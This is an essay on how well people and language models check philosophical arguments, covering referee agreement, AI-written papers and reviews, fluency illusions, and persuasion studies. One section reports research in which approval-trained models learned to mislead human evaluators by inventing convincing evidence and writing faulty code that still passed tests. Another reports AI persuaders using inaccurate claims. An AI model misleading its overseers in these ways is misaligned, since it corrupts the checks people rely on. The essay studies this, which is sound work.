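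The wording of a question also influenced philosophers' answers. Participants chose between a programme that would certainly save some of the people in a disaster and a gamble that might save everyone or no one. When the question gave the results as the number of people saved, 32 per cent of philosophers preferred the gamble. When it gave the same results as the number who would die, 79 per cent did. The shift was about as large among non-philosophers, from 43 to 83 per cent.

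Philosophers may have an advantage in some cases. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five effects of this kind. One question asked whether someone should divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Laypeople's answers depended on whether the question mentioned saving the swimmers or killing the fisherman, while the effect on philosophers was not statistically significant. Across all five scenarios, the effects were somewhat smaller for philosophers, but this difference was not statistically significant.

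In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, the philosopher Regina Rini replies to the early studies. She points out that philosophers already know the trolley cases, so they are not doing the same task as someone reading them for the first time. She also distinguishes having better intuitions from making better use of them. A philosopher might have the same unreliable first reactions as everyone else but recognise which ones to ignore. Rini doubts that the studies measured considered judgements, the confident and stable judgements that the political philosopher John Rawls thought moral theories should rely on.

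The larger study partly addresses this. In it, 40 per cent of the philosophers said they had held a stable opinion about the trolley problem beforehand, and the order of the cases affected them no less than the others. They may have misjudged how stable their opinions were, but that would also be a problem, since philosophers can only rely on their considered judgements if they know which ones they are. Schwitzgebel and Cushman still find it hard to believe that the order would change the verdicts of the leading writers on the trolley problem.

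Judging a case also differs from evaluating an argument. A philosopher whose view of Switch is unstable may still be very good at noticing that a conclusion does not follow or that a premise is missing. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite 1991 research by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn, who found that philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups, including schoolteachers. Philosophical training may therefore help with some parts of checking but not others.

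But many philosophical arguments use verdicts on cases as premises. Someone might argue that killing one person to save five is permissible in Switch, that Push doesn't differ in any way that matters, and that killing is therefore permissible in Push too. A reader who has just read about Push is less likely to accept the first premise, so an author who knows this can mention Switch first.

In the 2012 study, the order of the cases also affected whether philosophers accepted general moral principles, such as the principle that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. The larger study did not replicate this result for that principle, so it is less clear that order affects how philosophers judge the more abstract premises of an argument.

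### How language models check solutions

Researchers can compare producing and checking more directly in language models, by giving the same model both tasks on thousands of problems. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 4,444 problems in mathematics, academic knowledge and verbal reasoning. Each model solved problems and judged solutions by all the models, without seeing the correct answers. The study measured how many correct solutions each model accepted and how many incorrect ones it rejected.

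The models tended to check a solution by working out their own answer and comparing the two. On hard problems, their own answers were often wrong, which made this method less useful, and they rejected more correct solutions. Zhou and colleagues had another model examine the explanations that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave for its verdicts. On hard problems, 39.1 per cent of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained a mistake in its own solution. This count is generous, because any claim about the right answer could count as part of a solution.

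A checker that works this way can do worse than a coin toss. Suppose a question has three possible answers and the checker's own answer is wrong. The checker will reject every solution that reaches the right answer. If the two wrong answers are equally common, it will also accept the half of the incorrect solutions that share its answer. Zhou and colleagues think this is why the models scored below chance on some hard verbal problems. A philosopher who judges papers by whether she agrees with their conclusions would make the same mistakes on any question where her own view is wrong.

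Mistakes by stronger models were harder to catch. Alibaba's model Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of the incorrect mathematical solutions by the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 per cent of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made arithmetic mistakes. Strong models were more likely to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Many philosophical mistakes are like this, since a theory of knowledge or free will usually fails because of a case its author did not consider.

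Models that were better at solving problems were usually better at checking solutions, but this pattern did not hold on very hard or very easy problems. On one set of hard mathematical problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60 per cent and Qwen2.5-72B about 40 per cent, but they judged solutions almost equally well. On the easiest problems, some models that could solve nearly everything still differed noticeably in how well they checked solutions, so a model that can find the right answer may still miss a subtle mistake in someone else's reasoning.

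Other studies have reached different conclusions about which task is easier for models. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check each step of their own solutions to difficult, open-ended mathematical problems. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right when solving. This supports the view that checking is easier. However, a model that approved every step would score the same on both tasks, so the higher checking scores show only that the models did better than they would have by approving everything.

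Models did much worse when they had to find a counterexample. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave models 324 incorrect programs from programming competitions and asked for an input that would make each one fail, then used another program to check the answers. Judging by its competition rating, OpenAI's o3-mini could solve about 49 per cent of the problems itself, but it found counterexamples to at most 9.3 per cent of the incorrect programs, even when it had a correct solution to compare them with.

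These programs were unusually hard to refute, because Sinha and colleagues favoured ones that had passed the organisers' tests before a human competitor found a failing input, and removed those that random inputs could break. The result shows that a model can be fairly good at producing correct work and still be bad at finding the flaw in work that is subtly wrong, as a philosophical critic must. Given how the programs were selected, it doesn't show that finding counterexamples is usually harder than solving problems. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do much better.

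Training a checker to find flaws can also make it worse at recognising when there are none. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained a small model on examples of counterexamples to false mathematical claims. Its score for recognising true theorems fell from 0.27 to 0. Further training, which rewarded the model only when a program confirmed its counterexample, raised the score to 0.66. No existing program can confirm a counterexample to a theory of free will, so it is unclear how to train a philosophical critic to recognise when an argument has no serious flaw.

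## Do referees of philosophy papers agree with one another?

Journals ask referees, usually specialists in a paper's subject, to recommend whether to publish it. Philosophy has no answer key, so researchers can't count how many of a referee's verdicts are correct, but they can check whether referees who read the same paper separately reach the same verdict. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which independent judges of the same work agree more than they would by chance.

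### Measuring agreement

Suppose two referees read the same 100 papers. Each accepts ten, and they give the same verdict on 84:

| | Second referee accepts | Second referee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First referee accepts | 2 | 8 |
| First referee rejects | 8 | 82 |

The two referees agree on 84 per cent of papers, but nearly all of that agreement is on papers they both reject. If each had accepted ten of 100 papers at random, they would on average have both accepted one and both rejected 81, and so agreed on 82. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible, so chance agreement gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. Here it is (84 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or about 0.11.

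This means that if the first referee accepts a paper, the second has only a one in five chance of accepting it too. If the referees had each accepted half of the papers and still agreed on 84, only 50 of those agreements would be expected by chance, and kappa would be 0.68. A percentage of agreement is therefore hard to interpret without the acceptance rate.

### What researchers have found

In 2010 Lutz Bornmann, Rüdiger Mutz and Hans-Dieter Daniel combined 48 studies of journal refereeing, which covered 19,443 manuscripts. The average kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.17. At that level, if two referees each accept one paper in ten, the second accepts about a quarter of the papers the first accepts. Larger studies tended to find less agreement, so the average may overstate it.

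Another measure, the intraclass correlation, averaged 0.34, which means that roughly a third of the variation in ratings came from differences between papers rather than between referees. By a standard formula, the average rating of two such referees would have a reliability of about 0.51, and a journal would need eight referees to reach 0.8. Averaging cancels out individual referees' quirks, but not a mistake they all make.

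The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice sent a sample of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, and one committee rejected about 57 per cent of the papers the other accepted. The 77 per cent agreement that Leike cites comes from the 2021 experiment, which covered 882 papers. About half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the process had run again. The results imply kappas of about 0.26 for 2014 and 0.35 for 2021. Both are higher than Bornmann's average, but each committee combined several reviewers' opinions. The organisers' 2021 analysis also suggested that accepting fewer papers would make the decisions more arbitrary, which is a problem for philosophy because many of its leading journals accept fewer than one paper in ten.

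Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later compared the reviewers' scores with each paper's citation count. They found no correlation among the accepted papers but some among the rejected ones, and concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but the result fits the idea that a critic needs only one good objection.

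No philosophy journal seems to have published a large experiment on referee agreement like the ones at NeurIPS. Authors have reported their experiences with philosophy journals in online surveys, but these mostly cover waiting times, verdicts and the quality of comments, not how often two referees of the same paper agreed. Anyone who wants a figure for philosophy therefore has to borrow one from other fields, and it's not obvious whether to adjust it up or down. Philosophers share a training in looking for gaps in arguments, which could make them agree more. But they also disagree about what counts as a good premise, which could make them agree less, and even mathematicians sometimes disagree about whether a proof is correct.

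Research on marking student work provides some indirect evidence. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, 2026) compared marks from language models with human marks. On 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions, all three human markers gave the same mark 76.7 per cent of the time, and two of the three agreed on another 20.5 per cent. The models ranked these answers in much the same order as people did, but did not do so for 55 scripts of five short essays each. When the researchers showed the models examples of marked essays, their average mark moved close to the human average, but their ranking still had almost no relationship to the human one.

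The models may be bad judges of essays. The human marks may also have been too inconsistent for any other marker to match, and Yeadon and colleagues warn that an unreliable human benchmark cannot support strong claims about ranking. Earlier work by the Durham group used an assessment in the same format, with questions about the history and philosophy of physics, such as whether Thomas Kuhn or Karl Popper describes physics more accurately. If these scripts came from the same assessment, they are closer to philosophy than the exam questions are. But marking short student essays is very different from refereeing a paper that claims to add something to a debate.

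### Why referees disagree

Suppose a journal receives a paper that uses Frankfurt's story to argue that people can be responsible for acts they could not have avoided. One referee recommends publishing it and the other recommends rejecting it.

The second referee may have noticed that "could not have avoided" changes its meaning halfway through, while the first missed it. In an experiment that Sara Schroter and colleagues published in 2008, reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* read a paper to which the researchers had added nine major errors, and found an average of 2.58. If every error were equally hard to find and reviewers worked independently, two reviewers like these would both notice only about 8 per cent of the errors. When Donald Fiske and Louis Fogg compared reviews of psychology papers in 1990, they found that two reviews of the same paper typically had no criticism in common.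 The reviewers seldom contradicted each other on a specific point because they were writing about different points.

Both referees may instead have noticed the shift in meaning and applied different standards to it. One might think the author can repair the argument in a footnote, while the other thinks the problem is fatal. The philosopher Neil Levy (2023) argues that a reader's attitude affects how good an argument seems, sometimes decisively, and that this is appropriate. A referee who trusts the author will look for an interpretation on which a puzzling step makes sense, while a suspicious one will treat the same step as a mistake. If Levy is right, the two can disagree without either being careless or unreasonable.

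The referees could also agree that the argument is sound but disagree about whether it is important. One might have read fifty papers about Frankfurt's story and see no need for another, while the other thinks this paper could change how people write about blame.

The rest of the disagreement is noise, since a referee might have given a different verdict if she had read the paper on another day, or straight after a much better one. Philosophers' verdicts on the trolley cases depend on the order in which they read the cases, so their verdicts on papers probably aren't completely stable either.

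A journal could separate these explanations by showing each referee the other's report and asking whether she had changed her mind. A referee who had missed an error should often change her verdict, but a difference in standards or in views about importance would usually remain. To measure noise, the journal could send a referee the same paper a year later, though she might remember it. Kappa alone can't distinguish the explanations. The distinction matters for an overseer because missed errors and noise show that referees are unreliable checkers, while referees who find every error can still disagree about how serious the errors are or whether the paper is worth publishing.

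Editors also affect how often referees agree. They reject many papers without sending them to referees, so the remaining papers are closer in quality and harder to tell apart. An editor may also choose one referee who knows the history of a debate and another who can check the logic. Their disagreement may then be more useful to her than two identical reports.

### Agreement without accuracy

If each paper has a correct verdict, at least one of two disagreeing referees must be wrong. Two referees who disagree on 16 per cent of papers must therefore have an average error rate of at least 8 per cent. But agreement doesn't show that referees are right. Two referees who rejected every paper whose conclusion they found absurd could have a kappa of 1 if they found the same conclusions absurd, even though they would reject every correct argument for those conclusions.

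Language models make this problem more pressing. In April 2026, Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* included a doctoral student's account of having a paper rejected by a well-known philosophy journal. One referee wrote detailed, generally positive comments and recommended substantial revisions, while the other recommended rejection. Someone who later saw the reports thought the positive one sounded like AI, and a couple of AI detectors rated it very likely to be AI-written, though the student admits that such detectors aren't the most reliable. In the discussion, the philosopher Daniel Weltman says he is 95 per cent sure that he has received one AI-written report.

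These accounts show that the problem may have reached philosophy, but not how common it is there. A 2024 estimate cited by Daily Nous is that language models wrote 7 to 17 per cent of the sentences in computer science reviews. Publishers' rules differ. Oxford Academic prohibits referees from uploading manuscripts to AI tools. Elsevier prohibits this too, along with using the tools to polish a report, which Taylor & Francis may allow.

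If a model did write the positive report, the student's case isn't a disagreement between two philosophers. And if two referees secretly gave a paper to the same model, they would probably submit similar reports with similar oversights. They would then agree more than referees usually do, even though neither had checked the argument.

One anonymous participant in the discussion gave Claude Opus 4.6 a rough draft that did not discuss a major literature. The model's feedback did not mention this omission and rated the paper publishable after minor revisions. It also did not flag an inference that depended on a questionable assumption, a problem the author discovered only after sending the paper to a colleague. This is a single case, and a more specific request might have produced better comments.

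Evidence from other fields is more favourable. Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University took 134 human reviews of 124 papers and had a Claude model review the same papers. According to Inside Higher Ed's *AI Article Review “Better Than Humans at Their Best”* (2026), three former journal editors who compared ten pairs of reviews preferred the AI review 87 per cent of the time. The sample was small, and the study had not been peer reviewed. The editors also judged the quality of the reviews, and a review can impress an editor even if it is wrong about the paper.

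King and Worthington warn that AI reviews may push research towards conventional conclusions. In Musgrave's *The Machine Starts*, a critic who thinks the study overclaims has a related worry that a fixed prompt would make permanent whatever standards dominated a discipline when the journal adopted the prompt. Either effect could make reviews agree more, because every reviewer would apply the same standards, whether or not those standards were good.

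### AI-written papers

Referees also have to judge papers that AI systems helped to write. In *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, Maximilian Noichl (2026) estimates that these make up about 12 per cent of the philosophy published in 2026. He used an open-source detector called MELD, with its threshold set so that it flagged 1 per cent of the material from 2021 and 2022, nearly all of which predates ChatGPT. If that error rate still holds, false positives account for only about one of the twelve percentage points. They would account for more if philosophers who don't use AI have started to write more like AI systems.

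The figure covers any text that a model seems to have written or processed, so it can include a paper that its author wrote in another language and had a model translate. Of the 11,954 papers in the sample of published work, fewer than 600 can have come directly from the two journals Noichl searched, *Philosophers' Imprint* and *Ergo*. The rest came from online archives, whose contents may not be typical of the discipline.

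Some referees probably failed to notice the AI text, but others may have noticed and not minded. To find out whether referees had become worse at checking, someone would have to compare the arguments in the flagged papers with those in other papers from the same journals. The warning from medical ethics is clearer, because the Prindle Institute (2026) connects AI-assisted writing in that field's journals with factual unreliability, and facts are usually easier to check than philosophical arguments.

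Referees and editors also disagree about which papers are AI-written. One philosopher told Daily Nous that after about twenty minutes reading a submission in their own field, they were completely convinced that AI had written most of it. The editor was not, so the referee had to finish the report. Kenny Easwaran has handled about a dozen suspicious papers as an editor and found only one of them promising enough to send to a referee. He identified another as AI-written only after the referee's comments had arrived. His experience suggests that editors can reject many weak AI-written papers quickly, but we can't tell from it how many better ones they never suspected.

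The number of submissions may be a bigger problem than their quality. *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Justin Weinberg, 2026) reports that AI-generated submissions have flooded some philosophy journals, and that editors of several leading journals plan to discuss a response at a conference in April 2027. The *Journal of Controversial Ideas* now checks its submissions with Pangram, a commercial AI detector, according to Delo's *Strokovna revija*.

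The best figures come from a management journal, *Organization Science*. Cohen reports in *AI is flooding peer review* that its submissions rose by 42 per cent after ChatGPT appeared, and that papers with more AI-generated text were harder to read and more likely to be rejected. The higher rejection rate suggests that reviewers can still filter out weak papers, though they may partly be rejecting bad prose. Unpaid reviewers also spend more of their time on papers that the journal will not publish. If they have less time for each paper, they may miss subtle flaws that they would otherwise have found.

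The largely AI-written article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* is a different kind of case, because the editors knew how Simon Goldstein had produced it. Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?*, says that the article acknowledged Claude's role and came with a report on how Goldstein had worked with it. The editor-in-chief, Jason Brennan, explained that the journal could not list Claude as a co-author because its publisher, Wiley, doesn't allow this. (Svensson dates the article to July 2026, though Linacre places its publication in August.)

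The referees' approval does not show that they checked the argument badly, whether or not they also knew that an AI had written the article. It shows that they were willing to recommend an AI-written paper if they knew, and that such a paper can pass as human work if they did not. Goldstein had also corrected some of Claude's errors before anyone else saw the article, so the referees were not the first to check it.

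The journal's later ban isn't evidence that the argument was bad either. Seth Lazar, an associate editor, explained in a statement quoted by Daily Nous that journals both spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers, and that there are few other ways to identify them. A journal could adopt a ban for that reason even if its referees were excellent at checking arguments, because an excellent argument from Claude would not show that the person who submitted it was a talented philosopher.

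## How do fluent prose and the feeling of insight mislead a reader?

A referee can't look up the right verdict on a philosophy paper, so she has to rely partly on how it strikes her. She may trust an argument because it was easy to follow, because a difficult step suddenly made sense, or because she couldn't think of an objection. Good arguments often produce these reactions, but clear print also makes any claim easier to take in, and a tired reader will think of few objections even to a bad argument.

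### Ease of reading

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily a reader takes something in. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in colours that stood out, such as blue and red, and others in fainter colours, such as yellow and light blue. The students judged the fainter statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearer ones significantly more often.

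The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Repetition has a larger effect on judged truth, about half a standard deviation in a 2010 meta-analysis by Alice Dechêne and colleagues. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repeating a false statement made it seem truer even to people who knew the right answer. Neat handwriting, a clear recording and a familiar accent also make a claim easier to take in, though they have nothing to do with whether it is true, according to Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*.

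Someone guessing whether a claim about an obscure city is true has almost nothing to go on except how easy it is to read. A philosopher assessing an argument has much more, so the colour of the print probably makes little difference to her. Good prose may matter more, because it makes every step easier to follow, including one where a word changes its meaning. Philosophers also meet the same claims in dozens of papers.

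Making a text harder to read is not a reliable remedy. In 2007, Adam Alter and colleagues reported that students solved more trick math problems when the font was hard to read. In 2015, Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and others pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect.

### The feeling of insight

In 1894 Bertrand Russell was walking back from buying a tin of tobacco in Cambridge when he suddenly became convinced that the ontological argument worked. He threw the tin in the air and exclaimed, "Great Scott, the ontological argument is sound." He later rejected the argument.

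Psychologists can produce a milder version of this feeling with anagrams. In *The dark side of Eureka*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) had 300 people judge statements in which one word was scrambled. Indiana Public Media (2023) gives the example "ithlium is the lightest of all metals". People who solved the anagram rated the statement as truer, even when it was false. The effect was largest, at 0.63 standard deviations, when they reported an "aha" moment.

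The group then tried claims that are hard to prove or refute. In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022), participants saw an incomplete sentence, such as "Free will is a powerful ____", with the anagram "oinliusl" below it. They had 15 seconds to solve it, then saw the whole sentence and rated it from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true). A control group simply rated the complete sentences. The researchers ran the experiment on 1,500 people and repeated it on another 1,500:

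| Average truth rating | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| No anagram | 5.75 | 6.22 |
| Anagram | 6.62 | 6.81 |
| Anagram without an aha moment | 6.35 | 6.52 |
| Anagram with an aha moment | 7.21 | 7.34 |

Ratings of claims with and without an aha moment differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation in both samples. In a further experiment, some participants solved the anagram ten seconds before they saw the claim, and for them aha moments made no significant difference. Contrary to prediction, solving the anagram did not significantly raise the ratings even without the delay.

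Prior beliefs may also explain some of this. People who already believe that free will is an illusion may find the sentence easier to complete, and so have more aha moments. The delayed group solved the anagram from a separate hint, without the sentence, so their beliefs could not help them. That could explain why the difference disappeared. It doesn't explain why people who solved the anagram inside the sentence gave higher ratings overall than the delayed group (6.94 against 5.98), since the researchers had assigned people to the groups at random. However, more than half of the original participants are missing from the analysis. Completing a claim oneself probably does make it seem truer, but it is less clear how much the aha feeling contributes.

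Philosophers often invite readers to complete a thought, as in a thought experiment, where the author tells a story and the reader supplies the verdict. If the verdict comes with a feeling of insight, the reader may transfer that feeling to the theory the story is supposed to support.

*Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* describes a way to give people aha moments for wrong answers, by priming them with related words and then showing them an anagram that looks like a word they expect. In *The illusion of insight*, Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues (2023) found that detailed warnings made false insights less common but did not prevent them.

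### Overestimating one's understanding

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. After writing step-by-step explanations of four of them, participants rated their understanding lower than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that it was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, and that other researchers have found it in experts as well as novices.

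*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work. Someone who reads philosophy can similarly mistake being able to state a conclusion and apply it to new cases for understanding why the premises support it.

Matthew Fisher and Keil tested arguments more directly in 2014. People rated how well they could justify their position on a controversial issue, wrote out their best argument, and then rated themselves lower. The drop was larger for people who cared more about the issue.

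People who discover that they understand something less well than they thought may not change their beliefs about it. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people who tried to explain how a policy would work became less confident that they understood it and more moderate in their political views. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the study three times and reported in 2021 that people's confidence fell but their political views did not become more moderate. An overseer who finds that she can't explain an argument may therefore still believe its conclusion.

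The difficulty of thinking of objections can also mislead a reader. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to list either two or ten ways in which an event could have turned out differently. Those who listed ten found it hard and became more convinced that the actual outcome had been predictable. Asking a reader for ten objections might similarly persuade her that there are few good ones.

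### Clear writing and obscure writing

The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the sense of understanding is poor evidence that an explanation is correct, because two common biases help produce it. Hindsight bias makes people who know a result think they would have expected it, and overconfidence makes them trust their own judgement too much. Trout held that a good explanation must be accurate, whether or not anyone finds it satisfying. Stephen Grimm replied in 2009 that the feeling is fairly reliable when a person's background beliefs are accurate. Grimm's reply helps less in philosophy, where background beliefs are often in dispute.

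In "The Seductions of Clarity" (2021), C. Thi Nguyen argues that people often stop investigating a subject once it seems clear, because nobody can investigate every question indefinitely. Anyone who wants to prevent further questions can therefore try to make a subject feel clear. Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories, which offer a quick explanation for almost anything, and bureaucratic statistics that reduce a complicated matter to a number. If he is right, a checker who finds an argument very clear may never look for the objection that would refute it.

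Obscure writing can also impress people. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber called this the guru effect in 2010. Readers who trust an author assume that a passage they can't understand must be profound, and they work hard to find an interpretation that justifies their trust. They give the author credit for whatever they find, and other readers' admiration encourages them to keep trying. The effect depends on the author's reputation, so it is compatible with the evidence that people ordinarily prefer claims that are easy to process.

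Both effects could lead readers to overrate a language model's arguments, since it can write very clearly and some users treat it as an authority. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that people may think they know whatever they can easily get from an AI system, and that trust in a source can make a shallow explanation seem deep.

### When these feelings are good evidence

Trusting these feelings is often reasonable. Most of what people read and hear in ordinary life is probably true, and true claims tend to be repeated more than any particular false one. For example, people who know where Osorno is all say Chile, while people who are wrong name many different countries. A familiar claim is therefore more likely to be true than an unfamiliar one. Christian Unkelbach found in 2007 that people can also learn to judge easily read statements as less true, after training in which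 such statements were usually false.

The feeling of insight often accompanies correct answers too. Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau (2022), in *Insight with stumpers*, cite several studies in which people were more often right when an answer came to them suddenly than when they worked it out step by step. *What about False Insights?* reports that correct solutions produced stronger aha experiences than incorrect ones.

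These studies used puzzles with known answers, often written so that the right one would fit neatly. Nobody can use the same method to check how often philosophers' insights are correct. Mistakes in philosophy are also more widely shared than mistakes about Osorno. Until 1963, many philosophers accepted that knowledge is justified true belief, so readers would have found this claim familiar whether or not it was true.

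How useful ease of reading is for judging an argument depends on who produced the text. Suppose half the arguments a checker reads are good, and 70 per cent of the good ones but only 30 per cent of the bad ones are easy to follow. An easy-to-follow argument then has a 70 per cent chance of being good. If a language model rewrites all the arguments so that they are equally easy to follow, that chance falls to 50 per cent, and ease of reading no longer helps her tell good arguments from bad ones.

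### Training for approval

A system trained on human approval might learn to produce these feelings directly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small language models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers trained both to score well on automatic substitutes for human ratings. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes for each program.

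Training made people approve the work more often, but barely improved it. The share of wrong work that people accepted rose in all three versions of the experiment:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewards based on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, rewards based on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

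After training, the question-answering model contradicted itself less and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and still passed the tests people wrote to check them.

In a later paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the experiment's training code cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions became unanswerable. The automatic judge did not see the passages at all. When they repeated one of the question-answering versions with full passages and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the other two versions. They agree that training on human feedback can give a system an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the 2024 results show how often this happens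 in normal training. Wen and colleagues defend the judge's limited information as realistic, since people often can't check a long source in the time they have.

The 2024 experiment is therefore weak evidence about tasks where the judge can look up the answer, but it may be more relevant to philosophy. A judge that can't see the passage can reward an argument only for how convincing it sounds, and a person rating an argument about free will has no passage to consult either. She can still test the logic and look for counterexamples, and the better she is at this, the greater her advantage over the automatic judge.

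### AI systems against expert persuaders

More recent evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In its four experiments, 6,923 people had text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders, without being told which. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

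The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings by 8.3 points compared with a non-political conversation, and the AI systems moved ratings by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI system that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. In the fourth experiment, compared with a neutral conversation, an AI system increased charity donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

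The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per message and the debaters 54. When the researchers made the AI systems write at about the debaters' length and speed, the systems' advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Checkable factual claims per conversation also fell from about 37 to 12. Groups of persuaders that made more claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

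Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds but did not assess whether the arguments were sound. Some people may have changed their minds for good reasons. The participants were members of the public discussing policy with a stranger, not specialists looking for flaws in a philosophical argument, so the study doesn't show how often an AI system could persuade a philosopher with a bad argument.

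Hackenburg and colleagues think that long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to think of counterarguments. This explanation may apply only in part to a philosopher reading a paper, since she can stop after any sentence to look for a counterargument. But if the paper offers thirty considerations in favour of its conclusion, she will still have to decide which to check.

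## How well do AI systems judge philosophical arguments, and how well do people judge theirs?

Researchers can test a language model's verdicts on philosophical arguments by comparing them with the verdicts of people who have thought hard about the same arguments. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) did this in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* for what they call conceptual questions, such as those about free will and consciousness. These questions have no accessible right answer and no agreed method for finding one, but people can make progress on them by considering arguments.

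The project assumes that evaluating an argument is easier than deciding whether its conclusion is true. People who disagree about utilitarianism, for instance, can still agree that the trolley problem is a sensible objection to it. They can also agree that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness hardly matters to someone who limits her theory to finite cases.

### Rating objections

The dataset contains 951 objections to 442 texts about ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind, AI safety, politics and other subjects. Most of the texts come from books, magazines, blogs and online forums. Language models wrote 478 of the objections. Cooper and colleagues chose some of these because their best AI judges disagreed about them, so the dataset includes cases that were hard for models at the time.

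Human raters gave each objection seven scores between 0 and 1. Centrality measures how much the text would suffer if the claims under attack were false, and strength measures how far the objection refutes those claims. Their product measures how far the objection refutes the whole text, so an objection that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.25. The other scores cover correctness, clarity, irrelevant material, focus on a single issue, and overall quality. Rating an objection to a short text took about 5 to 15 minutes.

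One of the texts claims that this argument derives an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers since David Hume have thought impossible:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One objection is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Premise 1 only reports a belief, and someone who thinks nobody ought to do anything could accept it. Another objection is that premise 2 is the moral claim, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do. The same raters gave this one 0.95, 1 and 1.

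Claude Opus 4, a model from Anthropic, scored the first objection 0.9. Its response acknowledged that premise 1 describes a belief, but still treated the "ought" inside the belief as a fatal flaw. Cooper and colleagues say this is a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much reasoning.

### How far the raters agreed

Cooper rated almost all the objections, and five other people rated some of them. In a separate test, four people independently rated the same 52 objections, and two more rated part of the set. They then discussed their disagreements in seven or eight hours of meetings. The rule was that they could change a rating only because of a point about the argument, not just because others disagreed.

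This is close to showing each referee of a paper the other's report. Cooper and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of ratings as a weighted average of the differences between scores, where 0 means the sets are identical. The raters' distances from the final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards.

Most of the large disagreements arose because raters interpreted a text or an objection differently, or expected different amounts of detail from an objection. Discussion usually brought their ratings to within 0.3 of one another. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether an objection's conclusion was correct still largely agreed about how strong the objection was.

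Raters still disagreed widely in three cases. In one, the original argument was that lack of money doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The objection was that it is odd to call a person unfree to walk if her government removed her legs at birth, but not if she was born without them. Four raters gave this objection overall scores from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how convincing they found the comparison. In another case, the proposal was to spread ethnic groups evenly across residential districts, relocating households if necessary. The objection was that people have a right to choose where they live. Its scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, partly because raters disagreed about whether anyone who made such a proposal would already have taken that right into account.

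These results suggest that people can agree fairly closely about objections when they share detailed rules and have time to talk. They don't show that journal referees could do the same, since referees have no such rules. The raters also worked on the project together, so they may have more in common, including mistakes, than philosophers in general do.

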